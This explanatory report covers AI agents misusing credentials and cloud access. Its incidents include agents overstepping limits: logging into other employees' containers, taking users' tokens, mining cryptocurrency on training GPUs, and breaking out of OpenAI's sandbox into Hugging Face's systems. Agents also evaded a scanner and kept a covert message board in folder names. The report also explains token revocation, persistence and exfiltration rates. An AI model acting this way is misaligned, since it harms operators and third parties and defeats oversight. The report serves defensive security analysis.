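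OpenAI paused access to the model, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and tested it by replaying earlier work. The monitor missed some actions that OpenAI rated low in severity. One was a clear case of excess authority. When a resource the model had been using disappeared, the model began logging in to the same employee's other running containers without good reason. It also tried to enter other employees' containers, but failed.

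### What system cards add

Anthropic published a system card with Claude Opus 4.6 to report how the model behaved in tests. The card reported an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model operated a computer, though not enough to affect the decision to release it. Irregular cites the card for the more specific finding that a model took authentication tokens from its environment, including one it knew belonged to another user.

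Anthropic reported something similar about Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier relative of Mythos 5. Its September reassessment gives an example of recklessness in which the model used low-level access to running programs to search for user credentials. *Claude Code*, a guide summarizing what the system card reported about Anthropic's coding tool of that name, says this happened with versions earlier than the released one. In some instances, the tool had explicitly warned the model not to do it.

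These findings are closer to the use of ambient credentials than the hacking incidents are, because the models searched their own surroundings during ordinary work. The warnings also rule out one innocent explanation for those instances, that nobody had told the model its limits.

### Blocked tasks, persistence and training

The companies give similar explanations: when an agent meets an obstacle, it keeps trying when it could report failure, and it treats whatever it finds as a means of finishing the task. Anthropic suggests that this habit might come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Some tasks have faults that let a model earn the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Others are impossible to complete honestly. A model that trains on enough of these tasks may learn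 that getting the result matters more than how it gets it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a direct test of this idea. Researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments where earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. They then placed it in simulated scenarios based partly on that summer's incidents, with another language model simulating every tool. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems inside and outside the company. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models behaved nearly as badly.

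The experiment shows that flawed training can produce this kind of conduct. It is less certain that it did so in Mythos 5. Anthropic suspects a partial connection, and during a month-long freeze in the spring it flagged more than 10% of its training environments for various faults. But the September reassessment found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, and the rate of such reasoning did not rise during reinforcement learning. Recklessness and biased reasoning may have different origins.

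An obstacle appears in nearly every case: the restricted document, the antivirus software, the mismatched credentials at PocketOS, the unreachable targets, the sandbox, the scanner. This is weaker support than it looks, because agents run into obstacles all the time and nobody writes an incident report when one stops and asks for help. As Irregular's refusals illustrate, agents often stop when a task is blocked.

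OpenAI's comparison with earlier models is better evidence for persistence. Those models met the same kind of restriction and gave up on the GitHub submission, while the newer model worked at it for an hour. The early version of Opus 4.6 fits the explanation badly because its persistence came partly from the test setup. It repeatedly tried to abandon its exercise, but a flaw in the setup prevented it from stopping.

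Forgetting instructions may also have contributed. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour acceptable for longer. A model that has lost track of a restriction can break it without being especially driven to succeed. This can't explain the scanner episode, though, because the model was clearly aware of what it was evading.

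In the PocketOS case, the link to training is only a guess, because a coding agent that misjudges what a deletion will affect could cause the same damage without having learned to cheat.

### The case for configuration failure

Many security specialists would first look at how the system was set up. *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) reported that experts drew lessons about operational controls and identity from the July incidents. On this reading, someone left a system unsecured or issued a token with too many permissions, and an error-prone program made a predictable mistake.

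The PocketOS case fits this reading best. A token meant for web domains could also delete production storage, and nobody at the company knew. If the token had only been able to change domains, the agent's mistake would have produced an error message. The agent still used a credential that nobody had given it for the job, but there is no sign that it understood what the token could do or that it meant to exceed its task.

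The Opus 4.7 case partly fits. The test's designers had given the fictional target a real company's name and set no boundaries, and the model became more careful when it saw hints that the attack was unauthorized. But it knew the company was real and almost never checked whether it had permission. Meta's case may also fit, but Meta has published too little to tell.

Misconfiguration explains how Mythos 5 reached the internet, but little else about the incident. Early in the run, the model's reasoning included the statement that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". Misconfiguration is also a poor explanation for what happened in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, because the institute had opened the internet connection on purpose. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that one agent in those tests created fake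 online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. The institute had deliberately switched off some safeguards, but it had not sanctioned this behavior. Misconfiguration explains OpenAI's scanner episode least well, because the control worked and the model tried to defeat it.

Treating such incidents as configuration failures is sound advice for preventing them. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. This view is incomplete only as an explanation of why the models acted as they did.

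### Why the incidents do not give a rate

Nobody knows how often agents use credentials they were not meant to use, and counting incidents does not help much. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Its later search covered roughly 481 million transcripts and raised the total to seven, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, though the two counts include almost the same events. The later search included many kinds of work in which the model had no route to the internet. Only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts showed enough sign of internet access for a closer look, and dividing by that number gives a rate of about one in 1.3 million.

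Calculating how often agents misuse such credentials would require a count of the times an agent met an obstacle and had access to a credential its task did not require. None of these figures includes that count. OpenAI has not said how many sessions its long-running model completed before the pause, and no one has counted the coding agents that found a stray token, as the one at PocketOS did, but did not use it.

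The number of incidents is also uncertain. Anthropic was looking for break-ins of similar or greater severity, so a model that read another user's token and did nothing with it would not have counted. METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but that too is narrower than using a credential they shouldn't have. Victims can't be relied on to report the incidents these searches miss, since neither of the two organizations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

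Controlled tests can measure how often agents take harmful actions, but only in the situations their designers build. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Even a perfectly realistic test would not show how often agents in real use encounter such situations, which depends largely on what credentials people leave within their reach.

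## How cloud permissions turn into computing power

An agent in a cloud can gain computing power by starting new machines, diverting machines that are already running, or paying for access to a model that another company hosts. The agent that summarizes logs, for example, could rent four extra machines, run an unrelated program on the machine it already runs on, or pay to have a hosted model read the logs for it.

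| Way to gain compute | Permission it requires | Who pays | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting new machines | Permission to create machines in a cloud account | The account holder | Quotas, approvals, a shortage of the machines requested, alerts |
| Diverting running machines | Only the ability to run code on them | Whoever already owns or rents them | Isolation between programs, limits on each program's share, network monitoring |
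| Spending on model access | A key or role that can call a hosted model | The key's owner, or the provider if it gave the usage away | Rate limits, restrictions on which models the key can call, spending limits |

A quota limits how much of one kind of resource an account can use at once. Customers usually have to ask the provider to raise it, so it also works as a form of approval. But a quota applies to the account as a whole, regardless of the task. If a company has a high quota for its ordinary business, an agent with permission to start machines can use any unused part of it.

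### Starting new machines: the DN42 scan

In May 2026, an agent ran up an AWS bill of $6,531.30 in about a day while trying to scan DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise the techniques that run the internet's backbone. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the agent's first message to the network. The agent wrote that its operator wanted an index of DN42 by the following week, when the AWS key the operator had provided would expire. The operator had handed over the key for this job, so it was not an ambient credential. The case still shows how much an agent can buy with one broad credential.

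The key gave full access to the AWS account, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. The agent decided that it needed to scan at 20 gigabits per second with capacity to spare. It chose five machines with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, and some smaller services. Each machine could carry 22.5 gigabits per second, so one would have reached the target speed. The agent then applied its setup template repeatedly, creating duplicates of the whole arrangement. Members of the DN42 community estimated that a rented server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

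The operator had asked for the scan, but nobody has reported that they asked for infrastructure on this scale. It is less clear whether the machines were unsanctioned, since giving an agent full access and a deadline could reasonably look like permission to rent something. The operator apparently saw the spending as the agent's mistake and concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". There is no sign that the agent rented the machines for anything except the scan. Other people may also have raised the cost, since Lan Tian's post has sections on misleading the agent and wasting its AWS traffic.

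None of the usual limits stopped the agent. The account's quotas were evidently high enough for several sets of these machines, and the agent's full access meant it needed no one's approval. The operator noticed only when AWS charged their card. AWS later agreed to reduce the bill to $1,894.

### Diverting running machines: ROME

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports a case in which nobody rented extra computing resources. The paper presents ROME, a model for AI agents that an Alibaba team was training by reinforcement learning on servers with GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital currency by performing calculations.

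The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. It had diverted GPU capacity from training to mining and, in one instance, opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba machine to an outside address. No prompt had asked for either action, and the tasks did not require them.

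This is a very simple case of ambient authority. The paper mentions no key or token used for the mining, and the agent probably needed none, because code running on those servers could already use the GPUs. A quota on new machines would not have helped, and a billing alert would probably have had little to detect, since the developers were already paying for the hardware. They say the mining raised their operating costs, but the main loss was capacity meant for training.

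Why the agent did this is much less clear. The paper describes the behaviour as an "instrumental" side effect of training, a word that usually means serving some further goal. But mining would not help an agent finish a programming task, and the developers do not say who would have received the currency, how much computing power the agent diverted or for how long. Their account also includes no transcripts, so an outsider can't tell whether the agent set out to mine or ran someone else's code that mined. The second explanation is conceivable because many of the training tasks came from public code repositories.

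Some retellings are more dramatic than the developers' account. SC Media's commentary column *The ROME Incident* dates the events to March 2026 and describes the agent authorizing payments from corporate digital wallets. The developers report no such payments, and their paper first appeared in December 2025.

### Spending on model access: the METR key theft

Hosted models are the quickest of these resources to use because the provider has already set up the hardware. In March 2026, human attackers stole from METR a key to such models and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks.

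A METR researcher had been running agents on a personal cloud machine that held a key to METR's account for public models. The machine was supposed to require a login for access from the internet, but a flaw in the application, which the researcher had used AI to write, silently turned the login off and left the system open for several days. Attackers prompted one of the agents to reveal its key, which made the agent a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. They also gave themselves lasting access to the machine.

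Nobody at METR had asked for this spending. The agent gave away the key, and outsiders used the credits. An agent on the same machine could have used the key for its own model calls, but nothing in METR's account suggests that one did. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR did not have to pay for what the attackers used.

Most victims do get a bill. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and received a $14,000 charge for a single day. Attackers had taken permanent keys from one of its machines and used them to call Claude models through Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models. The agency had built a chatbot on a small, cheap model and expected to pay under $100, but its keys allowed full use of Bedrock, and AWS had made every model available by default in 2025.

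Providers do not always forgive such bills. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that a team of three developers in Mexico faced a charge of about $82,000 after someone stole its key to Google's Gemini models. The team said Google had offered no adjustment.

Thieves want model keys because they can resell the access almost at once. Someone who steals a cloud key to mine cryptocurrency has to start machines, keep them running and convert the proceeds into money, which InfoQ estimates takes days. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* cites Unit 42's finding that stolen model keys can enter gray-market resale services within minutes. In one case, the charges approached $1 million.

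An agent would have less need to resell anything, because it could use the model's answers directly. But a hosted model has fewer uses than a machine, because the provider decides what runs on the hardware. The key's holder can send requests but cannot install other software or a different model's weights. The provider can also cut off access by cancelling the key.

### What $6,531 would buy

The DN42 agent rented general-purpose machines, which are poorly suited to running a large AI model. The same money could instead have paid for accelerators, the specialized chips (mostly GPUs) that these models normally run on. On November 28, 2026, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 per chip per hour. At that price, $6,531.30 would pay for about 686 accelerator-hours.

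Qwen3-Coder-480B, which ROME's developers used to generate training examples, is an example of a large open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. It has 480 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. If each parameter takes two bytes of memory, the weights occupy 960 gigabytes. One AWS machine with eight B200s has 1,440 gigabytes of GPU memory, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances powered by NVIDIA B200 GPUs now generally available* (2025). If the remaining 480 gigabytes cover the other memory the model needs while running, one machine can run the model, and 686 accelerator-hours would run it for about 86 hours, or three and a half days.

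The result depends heavily on the price. AWS charged $12.355 per hour for a B200 from July 2026, more than the market figure, according to Spheron's *AWS Capacity Blocks Pricing 2026* (2026). The older H100 is much cheaper. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave two mid-October prices for it, one from an index of actual transactions and one from the median of advertised rates.

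| Chip and price | Price per chip per hour | Accelerator-hours for $6,531 | Time on one eight-chip machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, actual transactions | $2.74 | 2,384 | 12.4 days |
| H100, median advertised rate | $3.53 | 1,850 | 9.6 days |
| B200, market price | $9.52 | 686 | 3.6 days |
| B200, AWS reservation | $12.355 | 529 | 2.8 days |

These figures exclude storage and network charges and hold only if the renter can get a whole machine at the stated price. The H100 rows apply only if the model is compressed to about one byte per parameter, because eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total (80 each). In that form the model would also fit on four B200s, which the money would cover for about a week. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each would need two B200 machines and use up the money in less than two days.

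The DN42 bill would therefore have been enough to start a large model and run it for days, but not months. At the November market price, one eight-chip B200 machine costs about $1,830 a day, or $667,000 a year. The credits stolen from METR were worth nearly eleven months of use at that price, but could be spent only on model calls.

Availability would have been an obstacle as well as money. A customer quoted by InfoQ (2026) said that AWS's top GPU machines are rarely available on demand, and that reserving them is "really the only way" to use them. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* describes these reservations as a way to book GPU machines for a future date. To use one of these machines, an agent would need permission to buy a reservation and would have to wait for it to begin.

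It would also have to pay in advance. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* states that AWS charges the fee when the customer schedules the reservation, so someone could notice the expense before the machine starts. The page listed one system of 72 linked accelerators at about $762 an hour, a price due for revision in October 2026. At that rate, the DN42 money would have covered less than nine hours.

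Other companies may have chips to spare when AWS does not. EconoTimes found 36 advertised H100 offers from 34 providers. But permission to start machines in an AWS account does not carry over to other companies. To rent from one of them, an agent would need an account there and a way to pay.

### Why spending stays hidden and how a bill exposes it

Cloud providers record an action much sooner than they record its cost. According to InfoQ, AWS's activity log shows within minutes that someone has started a machine or called a model, while billing data can be up to 24 hours late. AWS's budget tool relies on the billing data, so it reacts after the customer has incurred the cost. An agent that keeps starting machines can run up most of a bill before the first alert.

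*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an incident that involved no attacker, taken from a report by Google Cloud and its security company Mandiant. A financial company's agent was correcting errors in the accounts when its processing tool failed on a corrupted entry. The agent kept trying to fix the problem and made more than 15,000 paid API calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000.

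Billing delay can hide spending for a day, but it can't explain why spending went unnoticed for three weeks at METR, or why $1.8 million spent on an AI coding project went unnoticed for nearly five months at Amazon (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*).

METR says heavy usage looked normal because its evaluations consume large amounts of model access. Staff were also used to seeing odd errors about usage limits, many of which did not reflect high usage, and not everyone could see on the internal dashboard when requests were hitting those limits. METR was using free credits, so it had no budget to run out of, and at the time it could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

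Normal usage can be very high at AI companies. OpenAI's heaviest users of agents use more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026). (These tokens are the units of text that providers charge for, not the tokens that prove an identity.) One such user spends more in a day than the DN42 agent did. At a hypothetical company with 100 of them, they would spend at least $700,000 a day, and a bill the size of DN42's would add less than 1%. The METR theft averaged about $28,600 a day, roughly what four of these users would spend. By contrast, a $14,000 charge on an account that normally costs $15 a month is obvious as soon as it appears.

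A bill is still a good starting point for an investigation because it shows which account incurred the charge and for which service, and it goes to someone with a reason to question it. The provider keeps the billing record, so an agent can't erase the charge by shutting down its machines or deleting its files. The DN42 operator found out from a bill. METR had no bill to pay, but its usage figures showed an increase. Once staff realized that the increase did not come from any evaluation, they traced it to the researcher's machine.

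A charge, like the log entry for the payroll file, does not show why it arose, and some diversions of computing power don't produce one. ROME's developers started from a firewall alert, because mining on GPUs they were already paying for would not necessarily have caused an unusual charge.

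## How access can outlast a task and data can leave

The DN42 agent's AWS key was due to expire the following week, but the machines the agent had started had no end date. A rented machine normally runs until somebody shuts it down, even if the credential used to start it no longer works. Persistence means access or activity that continues after the task, process or credential it began with has ended. An agent's access can persist, as can a program it started or information it stored where later agents will find it, and ending one of these often leaves the others in place.

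### Why a short-lived token gives weak access

A stolen copy of a one-hour token stops working within the hour, even if nobody notices the theft. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, recommends one hour as the general maximum, but providers allow longer. Google Cloud lets customers extend a service account token's lifetime from one hour to 12, and AWS temporary credentials can last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*.

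Revocation can end access sooner, but someone has to notice the problem, and the system needs a way to act on it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid explain why systems often lack one. In a "stateful" system, applications consult a central server that keeps a record of every session, so an administrator can cancel a session there. In a "stateless" system, the token itself carries the necessary information and a digital signature, which a service can check without contacting a central server. This works better for very large numbers of requests, but there may be no central record to cancel.

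Clouds therefore tend to remove a token's permissions while leaving the token itself valid. This explains an apparent contradiction in AWS's documentation. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that such credentials "cannot be revoked", while its page on disabling them says they can be. The credential stays valid until it expires, but AWS checks its permissions at every request. Requests therefore fail, usually a few minutes after an administrator removes those permissions.

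On Google Cloud, an administrator can disable or delete the service account, or apply a policy that denies it access. Google Cloud advises waiting at least an hour before re-enabling a disabled account, so that any stolen token has time to expire. According to Kubernetes, a token tied to a pod stops working at the cluster's API server no later than about a minute after the pod's scheduled deletion time.

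Azure's longer delays arise partly because Azure writes group membership into the token when an identity gets its permissions from a group. Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations* states that customers cannot force the token to refresh early, and recommends giving permissions directly to the identity when changes must take effect quickly. *Managed Identities Faq* (2026), a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, quotes Microsoft as saying that even after an identity is deleted, its existing tokens remain valid until they expire, although some services check whether the identity still exists and refuse the request if it does not.

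People often discover misuse too late for revoking a single one-hour token to matter. The thieves who spent METR's model credits for three weeks had a key that worked the whole time. A copied one-hour token would have expired by the end of the first day, though the thieves might have been able to use their lasting access to the machine to get new ones. An investigator who arrives late therefore needs to find whatever has been supplying new tokens. It may be a program still running on the machine or a permanent key. For example, Google Cloud says its command-line tool can use a stored private key to request new tokens periodically.

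### When a token can create more credentials

If a role can only read logs, an agent that uses it loses access once the token expires and it can't obtain another. But if the role can create identities, issue credentials or change settings, the agent can do any of these well within an hour, and the result can last much longer than the token.

Cancelling a token does not cancel the credentials of a new identity created with it. An hour of access is enough to create a key with no expiry date if that access includes permission to issue credentials. Changing a setting can also prolong access, without creating a new secret. In an example from Microsoft, a user with permission to assign a managed identity can attach it to a different resource and use all its permissions there. The identity would stay attached to that resource even if the original machine were shut down.

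Google Cloud advises customers to block a compromised credential, then check whether anyone created new keys or user accounts during the incident and look for unexpected machines, service accounts and storage. It also advises them to remove any role that may have let an unauthorized identity issue tokens. Google offers a setting that stops people from creating permanent service account keys.

The most powerful credential of this kind is a signing key, the secret that an identity service uses to sign its tokens. Services accept a token because its signature is genuine, so anyone who holds the key can produce tokens they will trust. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe two cases of human attackers doing this. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, discovered in December 2020, attackers forged signed login statements to get past additional login checks. In another campaign, attackers used a key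 stolen from a cloud provider's commercial service to enter government email systems, which should have rejected that key, and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

Short token lifetimes offer little protection against someone who holds the signing key, because they can sign another token. Services have to stop trusting the key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid advise organizations to remove it from their published lists of valid keys and destroy every copy, including backups. They also recommend replacing signing keys every 30 days if many customers of a cloud service share the key, every three months if only one customer uses it, and every year if the system is on an organization's own premises.

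### Access, running programs and leftover information

According to a post on API Evangelist (2026), a blog about software interfaces, "revoking" an agent could apply to one token, one run, every sub-agent, every running job, or everything the run created. An administrator who cancels only the token may believe the incident is over while a job the agent started is still running.

| What persists | Example | What ends it | What may leave it in place |
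|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A key that an agent copied, or an account it created | Expiry, or revoking the credential and removing the account | Rebuilding the machine, because the key or account may exist elsewhere |
| A running program | A machine or pod that an agent started | Stopping it, or rebuilding the machine from a clean copy | Expiry of the token that started it |
| Stored information | A note, script or password in shared storage | Deleting the store, or closing it to later agents | Revoking the first agent's credentials and rebuilding its machine |

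OpenAI had to deal with all of these after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, in the first hours of July 20 responders stopped six pods that its models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts, and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used as a shared message board. They also reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding the whole cluster.

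Such a clean-up has to be thorough because one kind of persistence can restore another. For example, a program left on a machine can collect new tokens. Conversely, Google Cloud warns that an attacker who has copied tokens can keep using them after losing access to the machine they came from.

Agents can use stored information to regain access even when no program is running and every token has expired. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found signing-key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of a software store, and used them to create a new administrator token. OpenAI notes that the agents didn't need to keep a program hidden on the target, because they could create new credentials whenever they wanted. Agents often start a new run with no memory of previous ones, but a shared store can preserve information that would otherwise be lost between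 runs.

Deleting the store solves this, but investigators may want to keep its contents as evidence. Blocking agents from reading it is enough, and disabling a storage area can do that.

However, deleting a store does not remove a habit that a model learned in training, because the habit is part of the model's weights. The model behind the message board in July had trained during a period when agents already had an earlier board. OpenAI found that training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication, and thinks this probably made the idea more obvious to the model later.

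### Ways out of an environment without internet access

Exfiltration means moving data out of the environment meant to hold it. Blocking the environment's connection to the internet stops only direct connections. If a program inside can send requests to a second service that can reach the internet, that service may act as a confused deputy and send the data out for the program.

Agents in OpenAI's test environment needed to install software packages, and an internal service supplied them so that the agents would not have to contact public sites. The workloads had no direct internet access, but OpenAI concluded that this restriction was not enough while they could reach and exploit other systems that did have access. The general types of system it lists are shared services, cloud infrastructure, private network links and other connected systems.

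Asking whether an agent "has internet access" can therefore falsely reassure a reviewer. The reviewer needs to trace each permitted connection, including the onward connections of the services it reaches, and consider what each one could carry. Someone may have approved every connection without considering the path as a whole, as with the four modest permissions in Hartman's example.

An agent whose cloud permissions let it change network settings may be able to add a path that did not exist during the review. During the July 19 activity, agents created public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud, which may have exposed a small part of its internal infrastructure to internet traffic. OpenAI has since added controls meant to prevent workloads from changing their own network boundaries. It also bars high-risk workloads from direct and indirect internet access, except for a cached service for specific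 jobs.

A mistake that exposes data can be permanent because, as API Evangelist puts it, cancelling a token cannot "un-disclose a secret". Changing a stolen password makes the copy useless, but there is no equivalent remedy for stolen documents or model weights.

### How long model weights take to copy

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte.

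The time needed to copy data is its size divided by the connection speed. Network speeds are often given in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so a connection of one gigabit per second carries 125 megabytes per second. Copying one terabyte takes 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) at that speed and a million seconds (about 11.6 days) at one megabyte per second.

| Data | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 megabyte per second |
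|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters, two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 23.1 days |
| One trillion parameters, one byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 11.6 days |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, two bytes each | 960 gigabytes | 2.1 hours | 11.1 days |
| A private file that agents took in July 2026 | 731 megabytes | 6 seconds | 12 minutes |

These times assume that the copy uses the whole connection without interruption. At the faster speed, someone could copy the trillion-parameter model overnight. At the slower speed, defenders would have more than a week to notice, and any attempt to copy faster would stand out.

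Whether a week is enough depends on how quickly the defenders detect a problem. To be sure of catching a theft before it finishes, they need to keep the transfer rate below the size of the weights divided by the detection time. If detection takes three weeks, as it did with METR's stolen key, a one-terabyte model needs a limit of about 550 kilobytes per second. In OpenAI's case, agents reached the internet early on July 8, and responders began stopping the runs late on July 19. Over those 11.7 days, a steady megabyte per second would have carried slightly more than a terabyte. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI reports no theft of weights.

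The limit also has to apply to the total data leaving the protected area, because separate allowances for many machines can add up to a fast connection.

A low limit is practical only if legitimate traffic is much smaller than the weights, as text traffic often is. A limit of one megabyte per second allows roughly 170,000 English words per second, at about six bytes per word including the space. A service that produces video or a company that regularly moves weights between data centres would need far more.

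The clearest published account of such limits is Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, which announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" (egress is outbound traffic) among more than 100 security measures for Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is a tier of safeguards that Anthropic designed to withstand sophisticated attackers short of national governments. If unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is copying the model's weights, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had already taken over much of its systems. Setting the limits also forced staff to learn how data was leaving the company's internal systems.

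OpenAI's plan after the July intrusion is less specific about rates. OpenAI is restricting outbound connections from its research clusters to a small set of approved destinations and monitoring those connections for signs of exfiltration and unusual volumes of data. Neither company has given a figure in these accounts, so outsiders cannot do the calculation above for a real laboratory. Keeping the figure private is sensible, since a thief could use it to plan.

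The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) proposes stricter protection, intended to secure AI systems against the most capable governments by 2028 or 2029. Its *Security Architecture* keeps weights in isolated enclaves with physical limits on bandwidth, so that the weights stay inside even if other protections fail. Transfers between enclaves must use encrypted physical media if they are too large for the limit. The standard is a target for future facilities and does not describe current laboratory practice.

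Bandwidth limits protect small files and secrets much less. At a speed that would make a trillion-parameter model take 11 days to transfer, the 731-megabyte file in the table would have taken 12 minutes, and a password or signing key would transfer almost instantly. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) makes a similar point about the ideas behind AI models, where a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give away a valuable technique. An agent that wants lasting access would usually need to move only a credential or a short program, so a limit designed around the size of model weights will hardly slow it.

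### Stealing a model and using it where it runs

Anthropic protects weights because anyone who obtains them could use the model without the safeguards the company applies to its own service. The thief needs somewhere to run the model, such as a rented eight-chip machine at about $1,830 a day, but the original owner can't switch that copy off.

An agent can do harm without copying its weights to other hardware. It already runs on somebody's hardware and needs only a way to send requests to other systems. Its instructions and results may be a few kilobytes long, so a data transfer limit that makes copying the weights take weeks would barely affect it. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were running in OpenAI's own test environment, and METR's thieves never possessed the weights of the models they used. Tests of whether a model can copy its own weights therefore leave out much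 of what it could do from where it already runs.

The owner's advantage in such cases is that it can stop the model, as OpenAI did. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the intrusion and locked the weights away. On July 25, OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model. Four days later, it found and shut down another version from the same family that was still running with little traffic. Even a company that controls all the hardware can't be sure a model has stopped unless it knows everywhere the model is running.

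## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At first the agents could do little more than install software packages. In less than two weeks they had administrator-level access at both companies, gained partly through credentials their surroundings supplied and partly through software flaws.

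### The test and its agents

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must capture a flag by exploiting a known vulnerability in a particular program. OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the most its models could do. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but the agents could install software from Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package store.

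*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the closest view of what the agents were thinking. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of those 1,200 later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

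About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. OpenAI says the two models are similar in scale, but it had trained the research model to be especially persistent and to work with other agents.

### A shared credential becomes a message board

OpenAI had given its agents a shared Artifactory credential so that they could fetch packages during training. The credential also let them store files, which their tasks did not require. The trouble began on May 12, when an agent that couldn't reach a protein database file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own requests. The credential's extra permission was enough for them to do this without a software flaw.

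By May 26, agents had found a flaw that let them use Artifactory as a confused deputy, sending requests to the internet on their behalf. On June 26, they exploited a different flaw to make Artifactory issue administrator credentials to agents that held only the shared credential. They used the administrator credentials to create lasting accounts and run commands inside Artifactory.

On July 4, heavy traffic from the agents caused an Artifactory outage. OpenAI then removed the shared credential from new workloads, closed off the June flaw and rebuilt the store, which erased the board. It restarted the tests on July 7, and the agents had a new board the next day.

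This time the agents wrote their messages into folder names. They could create folders without logging in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They could therefore still leave messages after the credential was removed, because any program that could reach Artifactory could create a folder there. The agent that started the main message board had concluded that its task was impossible, and its first message asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

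### From public tokens to production clusters

The agents had to reach the internet before they could attack Hugging Face. One agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. It reached the internet by exploiting Artifactory instead.

Outside, the agents acquired two footholds. The first was an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The account's credentials had leaked onto a public website, and the agents used the account to store data and tools. The second was a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. Anyone could contact the application without logging in, but the agents had to exploit it to gain full control of its container. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised.

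OpenAI (2026) reported in updates to its first public statement that the agents had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services during the attack. In two of the accounts, the agents only read data.

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The tokens had the same permissions as ordinary customers, so the agents could use them to publish datasets but could not see Hugging Face's internal systems.

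Early the next morning, the same agent published a dataset that exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face's servers read files. When a server processed the dataset, it acted as a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler, and returned the contents of its own environment variables, including production credentials.

That afternoon, a second flaw let the agents run commands on a worker, one of the pods that process uploaded datasets. They eventually ran code on 41 workers.

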